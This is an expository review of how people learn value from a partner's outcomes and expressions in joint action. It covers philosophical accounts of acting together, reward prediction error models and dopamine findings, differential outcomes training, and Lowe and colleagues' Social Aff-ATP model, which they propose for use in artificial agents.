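# Learning value from other people's reactions: neural accounts of shared value in joint action, and their use in artificial agents

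## Joint action, value and social signals: the basic ideas

In joint action, two or more agents coordinate what they do, in space and time, to bring about a change together. Examples include washing dishes with someone, playing a duet and helping a child get dressed. Most research deals with timing and intention, or how each person knows what the other is about to do and in what sense they mean to do it together. A smaller literature deals with value, or how people who act together learn what is worth doing by seeing each other succeed and fail and hearing each other's praise and complaints. Neuroscientists disagree about how the brain turns such observations into preferences, and their disagreement matters to engineers who want robots and other artificial agents to learn from the people around them.

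Two people carrying a table together are engaged in joint action. The table is too heavy for one of them, so they have to lift at the same moment, keep the same pace and agree on when to turn. Reacting to each other is too slow. Lowe, Almér and colleagues (2016) point out in *Minimalist Social-Affective Value for Use in Joint Action* that each carrier also has to predict the other's movements and adapt to them.

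### What it takes to carry a table together

Philosophers have tended to set demanding conditions for joint action. Michael Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, explains acting together by shared intention, which he builds from individual intentions. His example is a trip to Boston, but the same conditions apply to two people carrying a table. Each intends that the two of them move it, and that this come about partly through the other's intention. The second condition excludes a traveller who plans to get a companion to Boston in the trunk of a car. Each also intends that their detailed plans fit together and that they respond to each other along the way. Other things equal, each will keep the intention only as long as the other does. All of this is largely out in the open between them. Two strangers who walk side by side down a crowded sidewalk without colliding also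 respond to each other, but Bratman does not count them as walking together because they lack this set of intentions.

Bratman argues that much of this can stay implicit, in reply to the concern that it is a lot to keep in mind while carrying a table. The carriers may think only that they are doing this together, so long as they are disposed to notice and support each other's part. He also claims only that his conditions are sufficient for shared intention, so other psychological mechanisms might also produce it.

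Butterfill (2011), in *Joint Action and Development*, objects to Bratman's account by pointing to young children. Several developmental psychologists hold that children first act jointly around their first birthday, and that tidying up toys or bouncing a ball on a trampoline with a partner helps them come to understand other minds. If joint action required intentions about other people's intentions, children would already need much of the understanding that joint action is supposed to give them. Routine can sometimes replace such intentions, as it does for colleagues who always meet for lunch at the same hour, but toddlers often play new games with unfamiliar partners. Butterfill concludes that Bratman's account describes one kind of joint action and that there is a second kind, in which people have a shared goal but need no shared intention.

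On Butterfill's account, agents have a shared goal when they act toward a single outcome, can identify each other, expect each other to act toward that outcome, and expect it to occur as a common effect of everyone's efforts. These expectations need not be beliefs, and they concern actions, so nobody has to think about anyone's state of mind. Butterfill imagines Amin and Bertram, either of whom could put a barrel into a boat alone. Alone, Amin would throw his arms around the middle of the barrel and tilt back. With Bertram he needs a quite different method, and the shared goal is supposed to explain how he comes to choose it, though it may not be enough to do so. *Shared Goals and Development* (2015) presents a counterexample to Butterfill's conditions and amends them.

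Psychologists mostly start from the broader definition in *Joint action* (Sebanz, Bekkering and Knoblich, 2006), which counts any coordination to bring about a change in the environment as joint action. They explain successful coordination by people's ability to share representations of objects and tasks, predict each other's actions, and work out the combined effects of their own and others' actions. *Joint action* also uses a table as an example. Someone is dragging a large table with his hands behind his back, and an onlooker realises that he is trying to see the obstacles in front of him. Knowing his goal, she can help by taking the other end with her hands in front of her, which complements his action rather than copying it.

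The least demanding proposal is *A minimal architecture for joint action* (Vesper, Butterfill and colleagues, 2010), which lists the components an agent needs to take part in joint action but does not try to define it. The paper's example is two people lifting a picnic basket by its two handles. One lifter has to represent the goal (the basket in the car), her own task (raising one handle) and the fact that her task alone will not achieve the goal. The paper's notation for this is "ME + X", where X may be another person or just some other force. She has to monitor whether her task and the goal are on course, and when timing is tight she has to predict what X will do next. She can also make herself easier to predict, for instance by exaggerating a movement, which the paper calls a coordination smoother. She does not need to represent her partner's task, although experiments show that adults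 tend to do so even when this doesn't help them.

Chimpanzees may come close to this minimum. In one experiment that Vesper and colleagues discuss, two chimpanzees could reach a shelf of food only by pulling both ends of a rope at about the same time, and they succeeded. Each animal may have understood the other's part, or may just have learned to wait until the rope went taut.

A goal, a task, some monitoring and some prediction are enough to explain how the carriers move the table, but they leave out how well or badly each carrier thinks it is going. Lowe and colleagues regard this as a gap in the minimal accounts. A carrier who sees her partner's face tense up as they reach the doorway learns that something bad is coming, perhaps without having to follow his hands and feet. Lowe and colleagues hypothesize that people use one learned system of values for themselves and for a partner, which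 depends on a particular theory of how values are learned.

### Value and the reward prediction error

Value is a learned estimate of how good or bad a stimulus, action or outcome will be. Many neuroscientists think of it as a common currency, a single scale on which the brain can compare food with money or safety with leisure. Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, adds that the scale must represent how much better one option is than another, because a ranking alone would not be a currency. Critics object that people often choose by rules of thumb, and that some learning methods directly adjust the tendency to take an action without storing a value for it. Sripada replies that even these methods use a common measure of reward during learning, but he grants that the view is empirical and could be false in some domains.

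The simplest account of how a learner acquires a value needs one line:

V ← V + α(r − V)

V is the current estimate and r is the reward the learner has just received. The difference r − V is the reward prediction error, which is positive when things go better than expected and negative when they go worse. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets what fraction of the error is added to the estimate. Suppose a coin sometimes follows a light. The coin counts as a reward of 1, α is 0.5, and the learner begins with no expectation (V = 0). The coin comes on the first two trials but not on the third.

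| Trial | V before | Reward r | Error r − V | V after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0 | −0.75 | 0.375 |

The second coin is worth as much as the first, but it changes the estimate, V, by only half as much because the learner already half expected it. On the third trial no coin comes, and the estimate falls by half. If the coins had kept coming, V would have risen gradually toward 1 and the errors would have shrunk toward zero.

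This is the one-cue case of the Rescorla-Wagner model, which psychologists have used since the 1970s. The best argument for the model is an effect called blocking. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) recounts its history. Leon Kamin first trained rats until one cue fully predicted an outcome. He then presented a second cue together with the first, followed by the same outcome, and the rats learned nothing about the second cue. This shows that pairing a cue with an outcome is not enough for learning. The model explains why, since the rats already expected the outcome and there was no error to learn from. By the same logic, an observer who already knows exactly what a partner is going to win should learn nothing from seeing it happen.

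The Rescorla-Wagner rule treats each trial as a single event and does not represent time within it. Temporal difference learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced in the 1980s, applies the same idea from moment to moment. The value of a moment includes the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less. The error is δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t+1) − V(t), where r(t) is the reward at time t, V(t) is the value of that moment, and γ discounts the value of the next moment. Suppose that a tone sounds and juice follows two seconds later. At first the juice is unexpected, so the error occurs when it arrives, and the moment just before it gains value. On later trials, an error occurs on reaching that moment because it has a higher value than the one before, and the earlier moment gains value in turn. The error moves back in this way until it reaches the tone, and it stays there because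 nothing predicts the tone. After training, the error occurs at the earliest cue that predicts the reward, and the juice itself produces none.

In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported that many dopamine neurons in the midbrains of monkeys behave very nearly this way. According to Dudhabhate and Costa, between 55 and 80 per cent of the recorded neurons fired more at an unexpected reward or at a cue that predicted one, did not change their firing at a fully expected reward, and fired less when an expected reward failed to come. Researchers have since replicated the finding many times, but they have also found many dopamine neurons that do not respond this way. The timing also does not always fit simple temporal difference models, in which the responses to the cue and to the predicted reward change together. In the mice studied in *Opposite initialization to novel cues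 in dopamine signaling*, the response to a predicted reward shrank within a single session, while the response to the cue took weeks to grow.

Any early cue can take the place of the tone, including a partner's face in joint action. If the face regularly brightens just before a reward arrives, a learner of this type will come to value the sight of it.

### Three kinds of value, and where to look for them

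Neuroscientists use the word "value" for several quantities, so a claim that two people share value can mean different things depending on which quantity is meant. Ruff and Fehr (2014), in *The neurobiology of rewards and values in social decision making*, distinguish three. Experienced value is the worth of an outcome as it arrives, such as the relief two people feel when they set down a table they have been carrying. Anticipated value is the worth a learner expects, for example on seeing that the next doorway is wide, and prediction errors correct it. Decision value combines an option's anticipated benefits and costs into one quantity for choosing, as when the carriers compare the stairs with the long way round. Experimenters often find it hard to tell anticipated value from decision value because people usually anticipate outcomes while they are choosing.

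Most of the human evidence comes from functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen across small volumes of brain tissue and does not record single neurons. A handful of areas come up again and again:

- The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low on the inner side of the frontal lobes, tracks the value of options during a choice.
- The orbitofrontal cortex, above the eyes and partly overlapping with the ventromedial area, responds when people receive rewards.
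- The amygdala, deep in the temporal lobe, responds to rewards and takes part in learning which stimuli announce something painful.
- The striatum, a structure beneath the cortex with a rich supply of dopamine, shows prediction errors, especially in its lower or ventral part.
- The anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of each hemisphere toward the front, responds to pain and to social exclusion, and sometimes to rewards.
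- The temporoparietal junction, behind and above the ear, seems to help represent what other people intend, feel or do.

### What a partner's behaviour offers a learner

A learner can get information about value from a partner's outcomes, expressions, actions and evaluative feedback. Ruff and Fehr report an example of learning from outcomes, in which people who watch someone else receive painful shocks after a picture appears come to fear the picture without being shocked themselves. Expressions show how the partner reacts to an outcome or what outcome the partner expects. Actions are informative because someone who reaches for one of two boxes presumably has a reason to prefer it, even if the contents stay hidden. Evaluative feedback is the praise, blame, smiles or frowns that a partner gives in response to what the learner has just done.

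The same smile can be an expression or feedback, so the two are easy to confuse. A man who smiles because he has won money shows that the outcome was good for him. If he smiles at the woman who helped him win it, his smile may also be a reward for her. Ruff and Fehr put these cases in separate classes. In the first, people value what happens to others from the others' point of view, and in the second, they value what others do to them. Researchers who show participants a smiling face and find activity in the striatum have to establish which kind of value they have measured.

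### One circuit or two

If a partner's smile acquires value for the person who sees it, the brain might compute that value in either of two ways that Ruff and Fehr describe. On the shared-system view, which they call the "extended common currency" schema, the same circuit computes social and non-social value from different inputs. For example, the temporoparietal junction might supply information about the partner, while other areas supply information about the coins. On the separate-system view, their "social-valuation-specific" schema, dedicated neurons that evolved for dealing with other people compute social value. These neurons may well compute value in much the same way as the ones for food and money, including by using prediction errors.

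The one-circuit view predicts that a smile and a coin that a person finds equally rewarding will produce the same activity in the value areas, although those areas' connections with the rest of the brain may differ. The two-circuit view predicts that the smile and the coin will produce different spatial patterns of activity. These predictions are hard to test. Social and non-social neurons could lie side by side within one region, where a scanner that averages over a small volume of tissue might not tell them apart. A difference in activity may also arise because the coin was worth more to the participant than the smile, and Ruff and Fehr note that few studies have measured how rewarding each was. They find support for both views and do not regard them as mutually exclusive.

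Ruff and Fehr also observe that people often benefit from knowing how others have decided in similar situations. This suggests an informational view of social signals, in which a partner's signal is evidence about what is valuable and not itself a reward.

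## How expected outcomes guide a single learner's choices

Lowe and colleagues' 2016 hypothesis about partners builds on an older theory about individual learners. Psychologists developed the older theory in the 1970s to explain why rats learn faster when each correct choice earns its own kind of reward. According to this theory, expecting an outcome can prompt a response, much as seeing a stimulus can.

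### Differential outcomes training

*Enhanced learning and retention of medical information in Alzheimer's disease* explains differential outcomes training with the example of a meal. A learner sees a plate of soup or a plate of pasta, then chooses between a spoon and a fork. In ordinary training, the experimenter gives the same reward for every correct choice or picks one at random from several. In differential outcomes training, each correct stimulus-response pair has its own reward. Choosing the spoon for the soup might always earn the words "well done", and choosing the fork for the pasta might always earn a picture. This doesn't require giving the learner more rewards than in ordinary training.

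*The Differential Outcomes Procedure Enhances Adherence to Treatment* describes the first demonstration of this small change, in which rats learned faster and ended up more accurate than under the ordinary procedure.

People also benefit from the differential outcomes procedure. *Quantifying the effects of the differential outcomes procedure in humans* (McCormack, Elliffe and Virués-Ortega, 2019) reviewed 60 experiments and pooled 43 of them in a meta-analysis. The pooled effect sizes for three measures of accuracy (overall, at test and in transfer) ranged from 0.57 to 1.30, where 0.5 is conventionally a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. The effect was 1.04 in clinical populations, and it tended to be larger when the stimuli were hard to tell apart.

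Difficulty may also explain why the procedure helps only certain groups in some experiments. In *Learning and Recall of Medical Treatment-Related Information in Older Adults*, it helped older adults but not younger ones. Participants overall were 95 per cent correct by the last block of trials, so the younger ones probably had little room to improve. In a small pilot study, *Differential Outcomes Training Ameliorates Visual Memory Impairments in Patients With Alzheimer's Disease*, accuracy was 77 per cent with differential outcomes and 67 per cent without, averaged over patients and healthy controls. The patients were far less accurate than the controls (51 against 93 per cent), but the benefit of the procedure was not significantly larger for them.

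### Two routes to a response

It matters whether the soup and the pasta earn the same reward or different ones, which would not be the case if a reward only strengthened the link between a stimulus and a response. Associative two-process theory, which Trapold and Overmier set out in 1972 and Urcuioli later developed, explains this by proposing that a learner can get from a stimulus to a response by two routes.

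The direct route is a habit that links stimulus to response, so after a delay it works only if the learner still remembers the stimulus. The other route goes through an outcome expectancy, the learned anticipation of a particular outcome. The soup makes the learner expect "well done", this expectation grows during the delay, and the learner has learned to associate it with the spoon. Someone who has forgotten which plate was on the table, but still expects "well done", can therefore choose correctly. When both plates lead to the same reward, they produce the same expectation, so it can't guide the choice.

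Lowe, Rittmo and colleagues (2021) note in *Vicarious value learning by differential outcomes training* that an expectancy can help the stimulus, substitute for it or override it, depending on how the experimenter arranges the training.

The outcomes can be the same reward with different probabilities. For instance, a coin might always follow one correct choice but follow another only half the time. Kruse and Overmier suggested in 1982 that a learner comes to anticipate frustration when the reward is unreliable, and that this anticipation can partly control a response in the same way as an expected reward. Lowe and colleagues use this version of the theory because its expectancies are good and bad feelings about what is coming, which a partner might be able to see.

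### Transfer of control in three stages

The best evidence for the expectancy route comes from experiments in which the direct route cannot produce the correct response. These experiments test transfer of control, in which a learner chooses the correct response to a stimulus that was never paired with that response, because the stimulus and the response are both linked to the same expected outcome. For example, the stimuli might be pictures, the responses pressing a left or right button, and the reward a coin.

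| Stage | Picture | Response | Coin after a correct response, or after the picture in stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Training | S1, umbrella | R1, left button | Every time |
| 1. Training | S2, brush | R2, right button | Half the time |
| 2. Passive pairing | S3, kettle | None | Every time |
| 2. Passive pairing | S4, clock | None | Half the time |
| 3. Test | S3 or S4 | Left or right button | The learner's first choices are the evidence |

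In the first stage, the learner forms two habits, pressing the left button for the umbrella and the right button for the brush. The learner also comes to expect a coin after the umbrella and possible disappointment after the brush, and associates each expectation with the corresponding button. In the second stage, the learner has no buttons to press and only watches, finding that the kettle predicts a coin as reliably as the umbrella and the clock as unreliably as the brush.

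The buttons return in the third stage. The learner has never pressed a button in response to the kettle, so there is no habit to follow. But the kettle makes the learner expect a coin, and that expectation prompts the left button. The clock prompts the right button in the same way. According to Lowe and colleagues, participants typically favour the predicted button from the first trials of the test.

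An experimenter has to rule out other explanations. With only two new pictures, a participant who guesses the first one correctly can work out the other by elimination, so Lowe and colleagues used four. Participants might also reason that the kettle was rewarded like the umbrella and so must belong with the left button. Lowe and colleagues recommend moving to a new trial every two or three seconds, which makes such deliberate reasoning less likely but does not exclude it. The theory's predictions are the same whether the inference is automatic or not.

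The transfer also works in a different order. In a version that Urcuioli describes, learners acquire new responses to the new stimuli in the second stage, with the outcomes from the first stage as rewards. When they must then choose between these new responses to an old stimulus, they choose the one that earned the same outcome as that stimulus had signaled. The expectancy seems to connect the stimuli and responses that the learner has associated with it.

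Because the second stage requires only watching, Lowe and colleagues later proposed that a learner could watch another person's outcomes instead.

### One number is not enough

The learning rule from the previous section, V ← V + α(r − V), gives the umbrella a value near 1 and the brush a value near 0.5. These values are enough to decide which picture signals the better outcome, but they cause two difficulties for a theory of transfer.

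First, a single number mixes up how large a reward is with how often it comes. A whole coin half the time and half a coin every time both have a value of 0.5, although a learner might want to respond to them differently. Second, the brush's value is only a weaker version of the umbrella's, so if a high value prompts the left button, a middling value should prompt the same button less strongly. The brush needs its own signal to prompt the right button.

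Morén and Balkenius (2000), in *Emotional learning*, proposed a network that keeps two estimates for each stimulus. One is the magnitude of the reward, M, and the other is its omission, O. If time within a trial is left out, the estimates change like this after each trial:

M ← M + α_m · max(0, r − M)

O ← O + α_o · (M − r − O)

Each estimate has its own learning rate, and neither can go below zero. The first line is the familiar rule, except that max(0, …) discards negative errors, so M rises when a reward is larger than expected but never falls when a reward fails to come. In the second line, O estimates the shortfall M − r, the difference between the reward that should have come, M, and the one that did, r. O can rise or fall.

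For the umbrella, r is always 1, so M climbs to 1 and O stays at 0 because there is never a shortfall. For the brush, M also climbs to 1, but more slowly because only the trials with a coin change it. Once M has reached 1, each missing coin produces an error of 1 − O and pushes O up, while each coin produces an error of −O and pushes it down. If coins appear on half the trials, these changes balance at O = 0.5. O keeps moving around that value, between about 0.47 and 0.53 when the learning rate is 0.1 and coins appear on alternate trials.

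| What follows the stimulus | M | O | M − O |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coin every time (umbrella, kettle) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A coin half the time (brush, clock) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Half a coin every time | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The last column shows the ordinary single value, which is the same in the second and third rows. The network can distinguish these rows because it has both M and O. O divided by M is the probability that the reward will not come.

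### Why relearning is quick

Animals that stop responding because rewards have ended usually relearn the response faster than they first learned it. Psychologists call this savings. The simple rule does not predict it, because a value that has fallen back to zero has to rise from zero again.

The two-part network keeps its old learning when the coins stop. M stays at 1 while O rises to 1, so M − O falls to zero and the learner stops responding. When the coins return, only O has to change, and Lowe and colleagues give it the higher learning rate. If α_m is 0.06 and α_o is 0.3, a new learner needs 38 coins before M − O passes 0.9, but a learner that has completely stopped responding needs only 7.

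Morén argues that permanent learning makes sense for bad experiences because an animal risks harm by testing whether a danger has gone away. It is less obvious why an animal should never revise its estimate of a reward. If the coin permanently shrank from 1 to 0.5, M would stay at 1 and O would settle at 0.5, so the network would treat the smaller coin as if it were a full-sized coin that came half the time. In another version of their model, Lowe and colleagues let M fall slowly so that it can follow such changes.

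### Adding time within the trial

Morén and Balkenius's network has no timing mechanism, so it cannot represent the delay between the picture and the coin. Morén lists this inability to handle effects of time among the network's drawbacks in *Emotion and Learning* (2002). This limitation matters for associative two-process theory because the expectancy is supposed to build up during the delay and be present when the choice appears.

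Lowe, Almér and colleagues (2017), in *Affective–associative two-process theory*, therefore rebuilt the network with temporal difference learning. Apart from a scaling constant, their two prediction errors are:

δ_m(t) = r(t) + γV_m(t+1) − V_m(t)

δ_o(t) = −δ_m(t) + γV_o(t+1) − V_o(t)

V_m and V_o are the magnitude and omission estimates at a given moment, and γ discounts the next moment's value. The first error is the standard one, but only its positive values change V_m. The second error includes δ_m with its sign reversed, so a moment that is worse than expected from V_m pushes V_o up. When the coin is due, the trial is about to end, so the next values are zero and the second error becomes V_m − r − V_o, as in the rule without time. Over many trials, both estimates spread back toward the picture, and within each trial they rise between the picture and the coin.

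The simulated learner keeps time with a separate unit for each step since the stimulus, and these units activate one after another. Lowe and colleagues acknowledge that this is biologically unrealistic. The design implies a memory that does not fade, and it produces negative errors as large as the positive ones, whereas dopamine neurons show only a shallow dip when a reward fails to come. They suggest replacing the separate units with overlapping responses that become broader and weaker over time.

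### Sorting stimuli into good and bad prospects

The brush now has an omission estimate of 0.5, which is an in-between number. The right button needs a clear signal, so the network passes its estimates through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that pushes middling inputs toward 0 or 1:

Λ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(x − θ)))

The threshold θ is the input at which the output is 0.5, and β sets how steep the curve is. There are two output nodes, one for "reward expected" and one for "omission expected", and each inhibits the other. In simplified form:

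Rew = Λ(M − Λ(O))

Om = Λ(Λ(O) − Rew)

For illustration, suppose that β is 10 throughout, and that θ is 0.25 for the inner function Λ(O) and 0.5 for the two outputs.

| Stimulus | M | O | Λ(O) | Rew | Om |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella or kettle | 1 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Brush or clock | 1 | 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

The brush is followed by a coin half the time, but the network classifies it as "omission expected" almost as strongly as it classifies the umbrella as "reward expected". The learner now has two distinct signals and can attach a different response to each.

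This depends on where the threshold is. If the inner threshold were 0.6, the brush would produce a Rew of 0.91 and fall into the same class as the umbrella. In the 2017 model, the omission error adjusts the slopes and thresholds during training, so the learner has to learn the boundary as well as the estimates. The mutual inhibition is also essential because, Lowe and colleagues argue, both nodes would otherwise hover around 0.5 for the brush and neither could control a response. They present this as a prediction beyond the original theory, which does not mention inhibition between expectancies.

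The model uses a soft curve instead of a function that jumps straight from 0 to 1. A jump would sort the stimuli perfectly, but it would lose the gradual changes that produce savings.

### From expectancy to response

The remaining step is to connect the two output nodes to the buttons. Lowe and colleagues use a three-factor rule, which changes the strength w of a connection by a product:

w ← w + β · δ · a_E · a_R

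In this rule, β is a learning rate, a_E is the activity of the expectancy node and a_R is the activity of the response node. With only these two activities, the rule would strengthen any connection between nodes that are active together, which is called Hebbian learning. The third factor, δ, is the reward prediction error (here the omission error with its sign reversed), which strengthens the connection when the outcome is better than expected and weakens it when the outcome is worse.

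After the brush, the omission node is active. If the learner presses the right button and gets a coin, the coin is a pleasant surprise, which strengthens the connection from "omission expected" to the right button. If no coin comes, the connection weakens. The left button never produces a coin after the brush, so its connection with the omission node can only weaken. The learner therefore comes to press the right button when it expects to get nothing.

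In many reinforcement learning models, one part (the critic) learns values and another (the actor) learns which action to take. The critic's errors train the actor, but the critic's values do not directly prompt an action. Lowe and colleagues add a connection from values to actions. Transfer of control then occurs without further learning, because the clock activates the omission node, which already has a strong connection with the right button.

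### What the model has reproduced

An early version of the model reproduced two sets of results from differential outcomes training with children aged 4 to 8½ (Maki and colleagues, 1995; Estévez and colleagues, 2001). Lowe and colleagues call this a qualitative replication, meaning that the simulation showed the same pattern as the children but did not necessarily match their scores.

The partial reinforcement extinction effect is the more demanding test. When rewards stop altogether, a response that earned a reward only some of the time often persists longer than one that earned it every time. A learner with only direct stimulus-response links should show the reverse, because a steady reward should build a stronger link, which should take longer to fade. Some experiments find the effect and others find the opposite, even when each participant experiences both reward schedules.

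Lowe and colleagues simulated one experiment of each kind. In Kruse and Overmier's experiment with rats, a tone and a clicker signalled which of two levers would bring food. One lever always delivered food and the other delivered it half the time. After the food stopped, the rats' choices deteriorated less for the stimulus that had signalled food half the time. In the second experiment, Svartdal showed 56 students a red or a green light, followed by a sequence of two button presses. The students had to discover that the correct response was to press the opposite sequence. Svartdal confirmed 80 per cent of correct responses after one colour and 40 per cent after the other. When the feedback stopped, the students did better on the colour that had brought feedback more often.

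The two tasks look alike, but the rats had a different correct response for each stimulus, while the students had the same one for both. According to the model, this difference explains the contradictory results. Once rewards stop, the learner comes to expect omission after every stimulus. In the rats, this expectation is already linked to the lever that used to be rewarded half the time. The stimulus whose correct response was always rewarded therefore begins to prompt the wrong lever, and accuracy collapses. Lowe and colleagues call this "a sort of counterfeit extinction", because the animal has switched to another response rather than simply losing the old one. In the students, expecting reward and expecting omission both lead to the same response, so the change in expectation does no harm. The more frequently rewarded colour keeps the advantage of its stronger direct link to the response.

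The simulations showed both patterns. In the middle of extinction on the students' task, the simulated learners were right on 64 per cent of trials for the richer colour and 58 per cent for the poorer one. When Lowe and colleagues removed the expectancy route, the model no longer produced the rats' result. They then tested the model without the direct route, and it learned the students' task badly because early mistakes created misleading connections between expectancies and responses that nothing corrected.

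The model gives a good explanation of why two similar experiments disagreed, but this is not yet strong evidence for it, because both experiments were published first and the model did not predict their results. The model also reproduces the rats' result only if the omission estimate learns faster than the connections from expectancies to responses. If the order is reversed, the simulated rats show the opposite effect. Some of the contradiction between the experiments may also come from the choice of measure, since the advantage of the richer colour disappeared when Lowe and colleagues expressed Svartdal's results as a proportion of the students' earlier accuracy on a logarithmic scale.

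The model makes two testable predictions. If each of Svartdal's colours required a different rule, the students' result could reverse to resemble the rats', although the difference between 80 and 40 per cent may be too small for the learner to sort the colours reliably. If the delay between stimulus and response were short enough, the rats' result should vanish, because the expectancy would have no time to build up.

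### Amygdala and orbitofrontal cortex

Morén and Balkenius meant their network as a model of the brain. The amygdala learns emotional reactions to stimuli, and the orbitofrontal cortex learns to inhibit those reactions when they no longer suit the situation. In the later versions, the magnitude node corresponds to the amygdala and the omission node to the orbitofrontal cortex.

Some evidence supports each half of this. Morén cites studies which imply that conditioning in the amygdala is permanent or at least very hard to reverse, as the magnitude node requires. The orbitofrontal cortex seems to support fast, flexible learning when rewards change, and damage to it can leave an animal or a person repeating a choice that is no longer rewarded. Watanabe and colleagues reported that activity there during the wait for a possible reward correlated with the omission of an expected reward. McDannald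 and colleagues found that rats with orbitofrontal lesions had trouble learning differential outcome expectancies.

Lowe and colleagues describe the neurological and behavioural evidence as abundant. That is fair if the claim is that the amygdala and orbitofrontal cortex help an animal form and use expectations about outcomes. There is much less evidence that one region handles magnitude and the other omission. McDannald and colleagues attribute expectations of both reward and omission to the orbitofrontal cortex and part of the amygdala working together. Lowe and colleagues tested their model against choices and did not compare its nodes with recordings from either region. When they "lesioned" the model, they cut one of its two routes to a response, which is not the same as removing either region. They also write that they care more about whether the computation is plausible than about its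 exact location, and their predictions about transfer of control would be the same if the two estimates were made elsewhere.

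## One value system for self and other

In the second stage of a transfer experiment, the learner watches which pictures lead to a coin. In 2016 Lowe and colleagues proposed that people would learn much the same thing if the coin went to somebody else, because they use the same network to value what happens to a partner and what happens to themselves. They call this the Social Aff-ATP hypothesis ("Aff" for affective, "ATP" for associative two-process theory). It is a version of the shared-system view that predicts which button a person will press.

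### The same network with more inputs

The social version adds social stimuli to the inputs of the individual network and leaves its equations unchanged. A picture that appears in front of a partner feeds the same magnitude and omission estimates as one in front of the observer, and the partner's face can also be an input. For the estimates to change, the partner's coin has to work as a vicarious reward, a reward that goes to someone else but affects the observer's own learning.

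Lowe and colleagues compare this to Knoblich and Jordan's 2002 proposal about movement, in which a mirror system becomes active both when people register the outcome of their own action and when they see someone else achieve the same outcome. Social Aff-ATP extends the idea from the effects of actions to how good or bad the outcomes are. Knoblich and Jordan also included a system that adjusts each person's actions to complement the partner's. Lowe and colleagues include no such system and accept that their mechanism therefore explains less of joint action.

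They also allow that people may keep other records of a partner's values alongside this one, so evidence that the brain has some separate social values would not refute the hypothesis. The hypothesis would be doubtful if watching a partner never affected the observer's own choices in the way the network predicts.

### A transfer through a partner, step by step

The umbrella, brush, kettle and clock from the individual experiment can show how this works.

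In the first stage, the observer works alone with the umbrella and the brush, as before. She will later need the link from expecting a coin (E1) to pressing the left button (R1).

In the second stage, she watches a partner do the task. Whenever the kettle (S3) appears, he looks pleased a few seconds later. When the clock (S4) appears, he looks pleased half the time and disappointed otherwise. She can't see which button he presses. In one version, which Lowe and colleagues describe in their 2021 methods paper, she can't see his winnings either, so his face is her only evidence of the outcome. If his pleasure counts as a reward in her own network, she learns to expect a coin when the kettle appears, which is the link from S3 to E1.

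In the third stage, she is alone again, and the kettle appears with the two buttons. The kettle activates E1, which activates R1, so she presses the left button, the correct response, without having seen anyone make it.

The two links can work in sequence because the link from expectation to button does not depend on which picture produced the expectation. Any picture that produces the same expectation can therefore lead to the same button, including one that the observer has only seen in front of someone else.

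Lowe and colleagues describe the result as a "best guess", and it can be wrong. If the experimenter had paired the kettle with the right-hand button, the observer would start the third stage by choosing the wrong button.

The hypothesis predicts that social transfer of control will resemble individual transfer, with a preference for the predicted button from the first few trials. A network with separate values for the partner would not produce this preference, because nothing would connect the partner's expectations to the learner's buttons.

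### How much a partner's coin is worth

In the equations of the 2016 paper, the reward is either 0 or 1. This is a reasonable simplification for one's own coin, but a partner's coin may be worth less to the observer than her own. Suppose that his pleasure is worth only 0.6 or 0.4 of a coin to her. With the same illustrative slope and thresholds as in the earlier example of the sorting step, the network gives these signals:

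| Worth of the partner's coin to the observer | "Reward expected" after the kettle | "Omission expected" after the clock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.21 |

The opposite expectation stays close to zero in every case, so the observer still leans toward the predicted button. But a signal of 0.15 is so weak that a little noise or a stray guess could override it. An experiment that found only slight transfer would therefore be hard to interpret, because people might have a separate system for social value, or they might have one system and not care very much whether a stranger wins a coin.

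### What the observer is spared

Psychologists have long known that people learn from what happens to others. *On the origin of the reward function* describes a study by Albert Bandura and colleagues in which children watched a video of a person attacking a doll. Children who then saw the person rewarded were more likely to attack the doll themselves than children who had watched no video, while those who saw the person punished were less likely to.

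The children in Bandura's studies saw the action that they later copied. Copying raises the correspondence problem, in which the observer has to turn a movement she sees from the outside into a movement of her own body. Lowe and colleagues argue that social transfer may avoid this problem because the observer already has a response of her own and needs to know only what the partner faced and how it turned out for him.

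This advantage is clearest when she can see the coin. If she can see only his face, some of the problem remains, because she still has to match the look of his smile to a feeling of her own, and she can't see her own face.

The second claimed gain is that the observer can pay less attention to what the partner is doing. Suppose she has watched him carry chairs through a garden gate and seen his face fall each time. When they later carry a table toward the same gate, she expects trouble and slows down, a response she learned from carrying things alone. She can do this without having studied his footwork, and without having to learn about the gate while holding up her end of the table. Her response can also differ from his, which is useful when they have different jobs.

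Even when she expects trouble, she still has to predict his movements to know when he will lift his end or which way he will turn. Lowe and colleagues claim only that shared value may reduce this monitoring, and they think the reduction matters most when the joint action is fast or physically complicated.

Finally, the observer has less need for explicit rules. She can press the left button for the kettle without being told that the two go together, but she must already have learned which response suits which expectation. A complete novice could learn what to look forward to by watching a partner's face, but could not learn through this mechanism what to do in response.

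### Reasons to expect a shared system

Simplicity is one argument for the hypothesis. An animal that already has a network for learning from its own rewards could use the same network, with additional inputs, to learn from others. Lowe and colleagues conjecture that animals might have evolved to learn from observation in this way.

Lowe and colleagues also suggest that people may tend to represent a co-actor's values, much as they represent a co-actor's task rules. In an experiment by Atmaca and colleagues, participants responded to stimuli that were either compatible or incompatible with the required response. Incompatible stimuli slowed them down more when another person was doing a task alongside them than when they worked alone, even though attending to that person's task gave them no advantage. It also mattered whether they believed that the other person was acting intentionally. Atmaca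 and colleagues concluded that people have a strong tendency to represent a co-actor's task rules. Lowe and colleagues' extension to values is plausible, but the experiment concerned rules that link stimuli to responses and did not measure value.

Research on empathy gives more direct support. Lowe and colleagues cite reviews that attribute empathy to a core circuit that includes the amygdala, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the dopamine pathways. Accounts of how individuals learn value also include these areas. However, a region can contribute to both empathy and value learning without doing the same computation in each.

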